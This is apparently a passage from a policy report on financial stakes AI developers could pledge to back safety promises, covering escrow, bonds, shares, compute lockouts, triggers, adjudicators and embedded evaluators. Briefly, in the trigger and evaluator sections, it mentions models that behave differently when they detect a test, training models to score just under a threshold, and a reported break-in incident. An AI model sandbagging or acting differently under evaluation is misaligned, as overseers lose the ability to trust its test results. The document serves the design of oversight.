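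Under the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), an insurer can write a bond above these limits if reinsurers or other sureties take on the excess, but their combined capital is limited too. Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability* puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers at $1.2 trillion in 2025. If every one of them put a tenth of its surplus behind the same bond, they could carry $120 billion. A $97 billion bond would use four-fifths of that, and the same surplus has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Foreign reinsurers would add some capacity, but they also have other catastrophes to cover.

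Appeal bonds show how the market handles a very large guarantee for one customer. These bonds ensure that a losing defendant can pay the judgment if an appeal fails. Insurance Insider US's *Trump $464mn appeal bond termed ‘commercially unattainable’* reports that when Donald Trump sought the bond in 2024, a broker testified that bonds of that size were "rarely, if ever, seen". PolitiFact notes that some large companies have posted appeal bonds of $1 billion or more. A leading developer is more like those companies than Trump's privately owned business, so a bond in the low billions seems realistic.

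Surety insurers are currently very profitable, which might encourage them to try something new. Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026) reports a net profit margin of 45.6% in 2024, the highest since 2014. But it also reports that sureties have become stricter about which customers they accept. Chubb, for example, prefers clients with strong credit and a record of fulfilling their obligations. A large developer could show strong credit more easily than it could show such a record.

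Capacity can also shrink after a run of losses. A report from the National Academies Press describes a period when some reinsurers left the surety market and one surety reportedly capped its bonds at $250 million. Once results improved after 2004, executives thought a $1 billion bond was probably obtainable with the right partners. A developer should therefore promise to replace an expiring bond with cash if no surety will renew it.

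Regulators may lower a bond requirement when the market can't meet it. According to ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, some American states have cut the bond on very large construction projects from the full cost to a quarter or a third, to keep enough bidders. ENR cites Indiana's I-69 highway as a case where this backfired. An AI regulator that insisted on surety bonds would face the same pressure, and would probably set the bond by what insurers could carry instead of what the developer stood to gain.

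### Bank letters of credit

A bank that issues a letter of credit pays when the recipient presents the documents named in the letter, such as a signed finding from the adjudicator, without investigating whether the finding is right. A surety may investigate and dispute a claim, so a letter of credit should have a higher collection probability (p). It also gives the developer less protection against a mistaken finding, which raises the chance of wrongful forfeiture (w). The developer's shareholders bear the loss in the end.

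American law generally stops a national bank from exposing more than 15% of its capital to one borrower, or 25% if readily marketable collateral covers the extra. A bank with $200 billion in capital, which few have, could therefore issue an unsecured letter of credit for up to $30 billion. Providing $97 billion would bring four such banks close to their legal limits and leave them little room to lend the developer anything else.

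Banks would probably stop well short of this. In 1994 Exxon faced a possible $5 billion judgment over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and J.P. Morgan gave it a $4.8 billion credit line. Although Exxon had one of the best credit ratings in the world, J.P. Morgan didn't want to keep the whole risk, so it paid the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to take on the risk that Exxon would default.

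At an illustrative fee of 1% to 2% a year, a $10 billion letter of credit would cost $100 million to $200 million annually. The lending limit generally doesn't apply to the part of a letter that the developer backs with cash deposited at the bank, but a letter backed entirely by cash works like an escrow with an added bank fee.

These letters often last only a year. A well-drafted agreement would let the escrow agent or regulator draw the full amount if the bank declined to renew and the developer offered no replacement. Otherwise the stake could expire just as the developer got into trouble.

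### An unsecured promise to pay

A developer could simply sign a contract to pay if it breaks its promise, as coal companies did with self-bonds. The contract costs almost nothing each year, though lenders might count it as a debt and charge more for their loans. The developer can set the amount as high or low as it likes.

A promise to pay if a commitment fails can work while the company is healthy. In 2011, AT&T failed to win regulators' approval to buy T-Mobile USA from Deutsche Telekom for $39 billion. It then paid Deutsche Telekom the break-up fee they had agreed on in advance, which was $3 billion in cash, or about 8% of the price. AT&T could hardly deny that the deal had collapsed, but a developer could argue for years about whether a safety test met the terms of its promise.

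A developer might also have a legal way out of its pledge. American courts generally won't enforce a contract term that sets a payment far above a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, which they call a penalty. A court could see a forfeit meant to outweigh a $48 billion gain that way, especially if the model had hurt nobody. A developer could make the same argument against a voluntary cash bond, but a recipient who already holds the money is in a stronger position than one who has to sue for it. A bond would be much safer from this challenge if a law required it and fixed the forfeit.

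### Shares

Existing owners can place some of their shares in escrow, so that only they bear the loss if the pledge is forfeited. The company can instead promise to issue new shares to the recipient if it breaks its word, which spreads the loss across all its shareholders by diluting them. The earlier estimate was that a pledge of about 9.5% of the company would offset a breach that raised its value by 5%, given an even chance of collection. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that pledge is worth about $143 billion. To hand over 9.5% of the enlarged company, the developer would have to issue new shares equal to 10.5% of the existing ones.

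Neither method needs cash. Owners who place shares in escrow can keep their votes and dividends but can't sell, and some would want compensation for that. A promise to issue new shares lowers the share price a little, because buyers allow for possible dilution. A 2% chance of wrongful forfeiture over the life of the pledge would mean an expected loss of about $2.9 billion, much less than one year's holding cost for the $97 billion escrow.

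Shares are a poor way to compensate victims, because whatever triggered the forfeit may also have sharply lowered the share price. After a 60% fall, the $143 billion stake would be worth $57 billion. The risk of a drop in price matters less for deterrence, because a developer that breaks a promise usually hopes the model will succeed, and if it does, the owners forfeit shares worth more than when they pledged them.

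A share pledge also works better than cash at a company close to failure, where a larger cash bond can backfire. Shares in a failed company are worth nothing whether or not they are pledged, so a bigger pledge can only strengthen the deterrent. In the earlier example of a struggling developer, pledging about three-quarters of the shares would be enough if the chance of collection were 90%. It is hard to imagine owners agreeing to that, but a large enough cash bond would have had to exceed the value of the whole company.

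The developer could still escape by moving its best model into a new company whose shares nobody had pledged. It could also dilute a pledge of a fixed number of shares by issuing many more before the breach. The contract should therefore specify a percentage of the company's shares and cover any company that takes over the models.

### A share of future revenue

A developer could pledge to forfeit part of its revenue for some years after a breach. Suppose it pledges 10% for ten years, and revenue stays at $50 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic is likely to take in this year. The payments would total $50 billion, but at a 15% discount rate they would be worth only about $25 billion when the breach occurred. If revenue had tripled by the day of the breach, the same percentage would be worth about $75 billion.

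This form of pledge costs the developer little until a breach occurs, and the developer never has to pay a large sum at once. Shareholders bear most of the loss, although customers may pay some of it through higher prices.

The main weakness of a revenue share is that someone has to keep collecting it for a decade. The developer can shift sales to an affiliate, or bundle its models with other products and assign most of the price to those. If the developer fails, the remaining payments become claims in its bankruptcy. BP's pledge of oil income was easier to police, because oil fields can't be moved and inspectors can measure their output. Another weakness is that the recipient benefits financially when the unsafe model sells well.

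### Computing capacity that someone can switch off

A developer could pledge computing capacity as a hostage. An independent operator would host some of the developer's chips and switch them off if the developer broke its promise. The operator would not be allowed to use the chips or rent them out, so only the developer would value them, which avoids the expropriation hazard.

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes a national version, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This largely solves the problem of when to return the stake, because the United States can use the chips throughout and the arrangement can continue indefinitely.

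A developer could put a large amount of computing capacity at stake. Anthropic, for example, expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, or about $37 billion a year. If it lost a year's use of that capacity and still owed the rent, it would lose about $37 billion plus any profit the capacity would have earned. SpaceX would be a bad choice to control the cutoff, since it owns a rival developer and would benefit if Anthropic lost its capacity.

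Unlike a cash forfeit, a month of idle computing is a real cost in Schelling's sense. Customers would lose services they depended on, and some useful research would stop. None of this would be lost if the threat worked and nobody triggered it by mistake. With a 2% chance of a wrongful shutdown, the expected waste would be about $740 million, counting only the rent. Keeping $37 billion in escrow would cost about $4.1 billion a year on the earlier assumptions. A stake that may have to be destroyed can therefore cost less than cash, at least if mistakes are rare.

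Destruction also invites bargaining. Once the developer has broken its promise, nobody gains by leaving the chips idle, and customers will press the adjudicator to turn them back on. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers systems that lock or destroy assets automatically when they detect a violation. It compares them to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An override would give a powerful violator a way to escape the penalty, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

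Locking the chips for a set period seems better than destroying them. An adjudicator could lock them for a week after a minor breach or several months after a serious one, and could correct a mistake. The developer might rent capacity elsewhere, which would weaken the penalty, but the replacement would still cost money and might be hard to find at short notice.

### Model weights and licences

Software suppliers sometimes leave their source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. A developer could deposit its model weights in a similar way, but it would be hard to decide what the agent should do with the weights after a breach.

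Publishing the weights would hurt the developer, but it would also give everyone a possibly dangerous model. Deleting the deposited copy would achieve little, because the developer could keep another and outsiders would struggle to prove it. The agent could instead license an older model that had passed its tests to other companies, which would compete with the developer and reduce its profits. But each company that received the weights would be another place they could be stolen from, and the licence would lose much of its value when a better model came out.

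A developer could more safely pledge to withdraw one of its existing models from sale temporarily. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, for example, withdrawing it for three months would cost about $8.5 billion in sales. Maintaining such a pledge costs close to nothing per year. The main drawback is again that customers suffer for something the developer did, which could make an adjudicator reluctant to act.

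### Executives' shares and deferred pay

The people who decide whether to release a model may personally gain only a small fraction of what the company gains. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. A breach that raises the company's value by 5% adds $750 million to the value of her shares. If there is an even chance of collecting the forfeit, she would have to pledge $1.5 billion to offset her gain, while the company would have to post a bond of $150 billion to offset its own. She could pledge shares she already owns, or the company could pay her in shares that she receives only after several years without a breach.

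Smaller versions of this exist. Listed American companies that have to restate their financial statements must take back some of their executives' bonuses. After Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the bank's board cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay.

The annual cost is the extra pay the executives demand for taking the risk. A 2% chance each year of wrongly losing $1.5 billion is an expected annual loss of $30 million, and most people would want more than that because so much of their wealth would be at stake.

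The other shareholders could easily undo the arrangement, because in the example they gain about $74 billion from the breach and would need only $1.5 billion to reimburse the chief executive. The agreement would have to forbid reimbursement, including through a generous new grant of shares, and stop her from buying financial contracts that pay out if she loses the pledged shares. Even then, she might care more about beating a rival or keeping her job than about the money. And if the board wanted the release badly enough, it could replace her with someone who had pledged nothing, unless the agreement also bound her successors.

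### How the forms compare

The sizes and costs below are rough judgments drawn from the figures above, for a developer about as large and healthy as Anthropic.

| Stake | Plausible size | Annual cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | $20 billion, perhaps up to $100 billion | Up to 11% of the sum | The developer waits until it gets the money back |
| Surety bond | $1–3 billion from one surety, perhaps $20 billion from a group | 0.5–3%, plus the cost of any collateral | Sureties refuse, dispute the claim or don't renew |
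| Letter of credit | $5–30 billion | 1–2%, plus the cost of any collateral | Banks demand full cash cover or don't renew |
| Unsecured promise | Tens of billions while the company is healthy | Close to zero | Insolvency, or a court calls it a penalty |
| Shares | 5–10% of the company, or $75–150 billion | Little cash, some dilution risk | The gain from breach is too large, or the company moves its models elsewhere |
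| Share of revenue | About $25 billion, more if revenue grows | Close to zero before a breach | The developer disguises its revenue or fails |
| Computing capacity | About $37 billion for a year | Small while in use | The adjudicator hesitates to switch it off |
| Model weights or licences | Under $10 billion, falling as models age | Close to zero | Other companies' copies get stolen, or the developer keeps its own |
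| Executives' shares and pay | $1–2 billion a person | At least $30 million a person | Other shareholders reimburse the executives |

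## What triggers forfeiture and who decides

A large stake does little if nobody can say when the developer has lost it. The collection probability (p) depends mostly on the trigger, the event that makes the developer forfeit its stake, and on the adjudicator, who decides whether that event has happened. The example is still a developer that promises not to release any model that fails a named independent test.

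### Four possible triggers

A change to the published text is the easiest trigger to observe, because anyone can compare two versions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did so for xAI and found that its August 2025 revision used "may" where the earlier version had used "would". A developer could evade this trigger by leaving the text alone and persuading whoever runs the test to make it easier. This trigger also penalises legitimate revision more than any other trigger does, because correcting a commitment changes the text just as weakening it does.

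A notice period would reduce that problem. The developer could change its promise at any time, but the old text would govern the bond for another year and would continue to apply to any model already in training. This would delay corrections somewhat, but it would also prevent the developer from weakening its promise in time to exempt a particular model.

A missed procedural step is also fairly easy to observe if the step ends in a public document. Outsiders noticed when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Steps that stay inside the company leave only internal records. The usual way to evade this trigger is to complete the step superficially, for example by running the test on time but without trying hard to bring out what the model can do. The trigger penalises legitimate revision only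 when a required step turns out to be useless. A short grace period would excuse trivial lapses like Anthropic's three-day delay.

A finding that the developer broke the policy is the trigger closest to what people care about, but also the hardest to establish. In the example, someone has to decide whether the model failed and whether the developer released it. A preview for 50 customers may or may not count as a release. The developer can also withhold evidence, or argue that the model it released differs from the one that failed. This trigger doesn't penalise the developer for revising the policy, so it needs the notice period as well.

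Actual harm is easy to notice when it is large, but people may disagree about what caused it, and smaller harms are hard to define. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A developer can evade a harm trigger by blaming the user or settling quietly with the victim. If it has published a model's weights, it may not know what people do with them. Under this trigger, a developer forfeits nothing for revising its framework, but it also forfeits nothing if it breaks its promise and no harm results.

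For the example, a conduct trigger with a notice period looks best, supported by small forfeits for missed steps. The trigger requires a promise precise enough for someone to decide whether the developer has broken it.

### Whether existing frameworks are precise enough

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with equal weight on each of the four areas. Researchers scored every criterion from 0% to 100%, and two colleagues reviewed all the scores for consistency.

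| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies not adopting what others already do. The scoring counted completeness as well as precision, so a short, exact promise could still score badly. The researchers judged only what the documents said, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. They did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework.

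The wording is more useful than the scores for judging whether a framework could support a bond. Most of the companies defined dangerous capabilities in terms like "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". An adjudicator could rarely find that xAI had broken this promise, because "may" also permits it to do nothing. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, so a ruling on Anthropic would have required evidence about another company.

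Some clauses were much more precise. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Anthropic got full marks for setting its testing schedule by both time and computing power. But no company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals.

A revision can also make a threshold less precise. Google DeepMind originally defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, then replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates".

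Existing frameworks could therefore support small bonds for routine duties, but most are too vague to support a $97 billion forfeit over a release. California's law has the same weakness. It fines developers for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that wanted to post a large bond would have to write a separate promise for it, and might word that promise vaguely because money depended on it.

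### Ways of deciding

The quickest method is an on-demand guarantee, which works like a letter of credit that requires only the recipient's formal claim of a breach. In an English case from the 1970s, a British company agreed to supply greenhouses to customers in Libya and arranged a guarantee for 10% of the price. The customers never set up the payment arrangements the contract required, so the company stopped work. The customers claimed on the guarantee anyway, and the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay because only clear fraud would excuse it. Few boards would risk billions of dollars on a guarantee that pays out without proof of a breach.

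Under a conditional bond, the recipient has to prove the breach and often the loss it caused. This protects an innocent developer better, but it suits a safety promise poorly because a developer may release a failed model without causing any loss, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Large construction projects often use a standing dispute board. Under the widely used FIDIC contracts, the parties appoint one or three experts at the start and share their fees. The board visits the site, follows the work and normally rules within 84 days of receiving a dispute. The parties must comply with the ruling at once, even if one of them takes the dispute to arbitration. The board can also give informal advice before a disagreement becomes a formal dispute, if both sides ask for it.

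This would fit an AI bond well. Board members who followed a developer's testing from the beginning would already understand it when a dispute arose, and the developer could ask them about a proposed change to its framework before making it. But on a construction project, two opposing parties choose the board's members. For an AI board, someone independent of the developer would need to choose at least some of them.

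Arbitration usually produces a ruling that courts in most countries will enforce, with few grounds for appeal. Developers would like its privacy because it protects trade secrets, but that privacy could also prevent the public from learning that a developer had broken its promise. The bond agreement should therefore require the arbitrators to publish their ruling and the main reasons for it.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents and can hear a case the company never agreed to. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The main drawback of courts is delay. The $5 billion award against Exxon dates from 1994, and the Supreme Court did not cut the punitive damages to about $500 million until 2008. A developer would discount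 a forfeit it might pay in 14 years, if at all.

### The pandemic bonds

An automatic trigger replaces the adjudicator with a measurement. The World Bank tried this in 2017, when it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. If an outbreak met the conditions in the contract, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries facing the outbreak.

For a coronavirus, at least twelve weeks had to pass after the outbreak began. There had to be at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 of them in a second country, and a statistical test had to show that cases were still growing. An outside modelling firm checked the figures, which came from the World Health Organization.

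The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful outside the country. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency for Covid-19 in January 2020, and the twelve weeks ended in late March, but the growth test delayed payment until mid-April. By then more than 130,000 people had died, and the bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million.

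The measured trigger left investors little to argue about, and they did pay. But its designers had to guess years in advance what a serious outbreak would look like. They guessed badly for Ebola, and their precautions against paying too early delayed the Covid-19 payment.

An AI developer could also manipulate a measured trigger. It can train a model to score just under a threshold, or stop testing before it finds a higher score, whereas nobody could arrange for Ebola deaths in a second country to stay below 20. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Catastrophe bonds for AI would need some kind of measured trigger, but a bond against breach can mostly avoid test scores. It could use facts that are harder to manipulate, such as whether the developer published a report by its deadline or released a model before an evaluator had cleared it.

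### The cost of mistakes

Suppose an adjudicator has a 1% chance each year of wrongly taking the $97 billion stake from a developer that has kept its promise. The expected cost is

1% × $97 billion = $970 million a year

Mistakes also weaken the deterrent slightly. If the developer might lose its money even when it behaves well, it has less to gain from behaving well. With w as the chance of wrongful forfeiture and no other losses, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

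(p − w)F ≥ G

With G at $48 billion, p at 50% and w at 1%, the bond has to be about $98 billion instead of $97 billion. If w were 10%, it would have to be about $120 billion.

The more breaches a bond deters, the larger the share of forfeits that are mistakes. If a developer breaks its promise in only 2% of years and the adjudicator catches half of those breaches, the adjudicator correctly takes the bond in 1% of years. If it also wrongly takes the bond in almost 1% of years, about half of all forfeits would be mistakes, and developers would publicise them.

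A more cautious adjudicator would reduce losses from mistakes but require a larger bond. If demanding stronger proof cuts w to 0.2% and p to 30%, the bond must rise to about $161 billion. Expected losses from mistakes fall by about $650 million a year, but at the earlier upper estimate of 11% for holding cash, the larger bond costs about $7 billion more a year to maintain. For a pledge of shares, which costs little to hold, the cautious adjudicator may be the better choice, although the owners would have to pledge about 16% of the company instead of 9.5%.

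Making the adjudicator more accurate is better. Suppose a second panel reviews every finding and upholds 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. Then p falls only to 45%, while w falls to 0.1%. The bond rises to about $107 billion, but the expected cost of mistakes drops to about $107 million a year. Whether a panel could do this well depends on the evidence it sees.

Another answer is to scale the forfeit to the seriousness of the breach. The developer might lose $40 million for skipping a routine test, $830 million for cutting the last week of testing and $97 billion for releasing a model that failed. A mistake about a minor breach would then cost little, and the adjudicator would have less reason to hesitate the way West Virginia's mining regulator did with ERP.

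But a graduated scale can make the worst breach cheaper. A developer that expects its model to fail the test could skip it, pay $40 million and release a model that has technically never failed. The contract should treat releasing an untested model the same as releasing one that failed. An adjudicator may also compromise too readily. If it would take the full $97 billion half the time without the scale, but takes 10% of that sum 80% of the time with it, the developer's expected loss falls from about $48 billion to less than $8 billion. The contract therefore needs a minimum forfeit for the most serious breaches.

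### Who could judge a developer

The non-profit evaluator METR has already done work similar to an adjudicator's. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published an updated review and said it would do so again if further changes affected its opinion. An evaluator judging a bonded promise would need the same freedom to change its conclusion after a revision.

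Apollo Research, another evaluator, suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the developer state its safety claims and outsiders try to verify or falsify them. This format would suit a bond agreement, which could name the claims that matter and start the forfeiture process if one was found to be false.

Such an evaluator needs enough time and access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three outside researchers who investigated the incident had six days on site. They had so much material that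 they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Six days might be enough to warn the public, but it is too little to justify taking $97 billion from a company.

A government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has more authority and doesn't depend on developers for its income. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan notes that under this proposal CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A bond could give CAISI's findings some force without a veto, because the developer could still release the model but would lose the money. The deadline rule would still be a serious weakness, since an overworked CAISI would never reach the finding that triggers the forfeit.

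Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of waiting for a private industry of assessors to develop. It would probably have to hire people from the developers, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest. It would also need more money. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and a dispute over a $97 billion bond would involve almost a thousand times that.

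Auditors are the third candidate, and laws passed in California and Illinois in 2026 give them a role in overseeing frontier developers. Khan criticized a similar OpenAI proposal for annual federal audits because the developer would hire and pay its own auditor, hardly anyone is yet qualified to do the work, and the auditor would check compliance with a framework the developer wrote. State-mandated auditors will have the same conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. An annual audit could still show whether a developer had skipped a procedural step, but it would come too late to stop a release.

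Interest on the bond could pay for independent adjudication. If a $97 billion escrow earned 4% a year, 1% of the interest would provide about $39 million annually. The escrow agent could use that money to pay an evaluator that the developer had not chosen.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could supply much of the evidence an adjudicator would need.

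Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a commercial partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no standards exist yet for evaluators' access or reporting. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but its business ties to Anthropic would make it a poor choice to decide whether Anthropic forfeits a bond.

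Both developers also tried to limit what evaluators could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article carrying a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says they were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's terms then improved considerably. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilots involving four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives some of the main terms at both companies, drawn from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an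 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
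| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

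Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". METR will also work at OpenAI, on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but Mother Jones notes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes an AI safety researcher who complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge, and the published terms seem to support that conclusion.

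Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which would lower p.

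METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest thing so far to what a bond would need. But it is voluntary, and a developer facing a large forfeit would have a strong reason to end it. The developer should therefore forfeit at least part of the bond if it withdraws or refuses agreed access. Transluce plans to report which of its requests OpenAI declined, and an adjudicator could use such a record as evidence.

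### A drafting test

American officials have long experience writing promises that companies can't easily evade. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, can require a company to sign an agreement that reduces them. By law, the agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former CFIUS official in Homeland Security Newswire, applies this standard to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise written that way.

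The promise in the running example is better, but its loopholes for internal use and easier tests still make it ineffective. Outsiders can't verify it if only the developer sees the results, and they can't monitor it without access to the company's records.

A stronger version might say that the developer *shall not* use or release a new model outside a secure testing environment until a named evaluator certifies that it passed a specified version of the test. It might add that the developer *shall* hand over, within ten days, any records the evaluator requests, and that changes *shall* take effect only after a year and *shall not* apply to models already in training.

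This wording moves the hardest judgment to before release, when the evaluator decides whether to issue the certificate. If the developer releases the model without one, the escrow agent needs only to confirm that the model is on sale and that no certificate exists. Secret use inside the company would still be hard to detect. The developer would also put heavy pressure on the evaluator to certify the model, so the evaluator's fee and future work must not depend on its decision.

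## Who receives the forfeit and whether they would collect it

When the adjudicator finds that a developer released a model that failed its test, the escrow agent has to send the $97 billion to someone. The choice of recipient affects the collection probability (p), because the recipient often has to bring the claim, and anyone who can bring a claim can usually agree to drop it.

The recipient may sell a waiver cheaply, like the third party to the bet in Schelling's house-buying example. In the worked example, the developer gains about $48 billion by releasing the model. If the recipient is a research charity with an annual budget of $20 million, the developer could offer it $200 million to drop its claim. The charity would receive ten times its annual budget, and the developer would keep more than 99% of its gain.

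### Seven possible recipients

The table gives rough answers for each candidate.

| Recipient | Does it want to enforce? | Might it invent or provoke a breach? | Could the developer buy it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government treasury | Weakly | Rarely, unless officials are hostile | Yes, with favors as well as money |
| Victims' fund | Strongly, if the model hurt people | Unlikely | Yes, unless a court must approve |
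| Safety research charity | Yes, unless it depends on the developer | It might exaggerate one | Cheaply |
| Rival developers | Very strongly | Yes | Yes, by waiving claims against them in return |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if the reward is large enough | Yes, if the reward is too large | One person, perhaps, but not everyone who knows |
| Customers | Weakly | Unlikely | Not one by one, but perhaps through their lawyers |
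| Nobody | No | No | Easily, if anyone has the power to waive the forfeit |

A treasury can hire good lawyers and wait years for its money. But the officials who decide whether to claim don't keep any of it, and they may want the developer to succeed because the government buys its models or hopes it will stay ahead of foreign competitors. The developer could then settle with something other than cash, such as cheap access for the armed forces. Conversely, an administration that dislikes the developer could threaten to find a breach. Paying the forfeit into general revenue instead of the regulator's own budget would remove one motive for such threats.

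A victims' fund makes the most sense if the unsafe model has hurt people. Its trustees would have a duty to collect the money, and they could do little to cause a breach. If the model hurt nobody, though, no claimants would press the trustees to collect.

A safety charity would have a strong reason to find a breach in an ambiguous passage, since $97 billion is almost 5,000 times the annual budget in the example. It may also have reasons to ignore a breach, because developers fund safety research, give researchers access to their models and hire them. One remedy would be to choose the charity by lot after the breach, so that the developer wouldn't know whom to pay off beforehand.

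Rivals would watch a developer most closely, as Friedman hoped they would if they shared its liability. They understand the technology and often hire one another's staff. But a rival could gain even from a claim it expected to lose, because the dispute would distract the developer's managers and worry its customers. It could also provoke a breach by announcing a launch that made the developer hurry. If competitors agree to pay one another for releasing models too early, a court may treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which could violate antitrust law. The forfeit would also help a rival move faster, and that rival may be no more careful than the developer that paid it. It would be better to use rivals as sources of evidence than to give them the forfeit.

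Each customer has too little at stake to pursue the forfeit alone. Divided among 500 million users, $97 billion comes to $194 each, and many of them would want the new model anyway. The developer couldn't buy them off one at a time. But in an American class action, a few lawyers negotiate for everyone, and they may accept a low settlement that covers their fees. Judges often have to approve these settlements, which makes that less likely.

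Destroying the forfeit would remove the motive to invent a breach, but nobody would gain by reporting a real one. It is also hard to do with shares, because cancelling some makes the rest more valuable. If every owner had pledged the same proportion, cancelling the pledged shares would cost the owners nothing.

If the recipient might waive the forfeit too readily, the contract can deny it the power to do so. The escrow agent would then have to pay on the adjudicator's finding, whatever the recipient preferred. Someone would still have to bring evidence to the adjudicator, but it doesn't have to be the recipient of the $97 billion.

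### Paying the enforcer less than the developer loses

In an ordinary lawsuit, a successful plaintiff receives what the defendant pays. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, asked what would happen if the government separated the two amounts, keeping the difference when the plaintiff received less and supplying it when the plaintiff received more. Let y be the defendant's payment, x the plaintiff's award, b the defendant's legal costs and q(x) the chance that the victim sues. After an accident, the defendant expects to lose

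q(x)(y + b)

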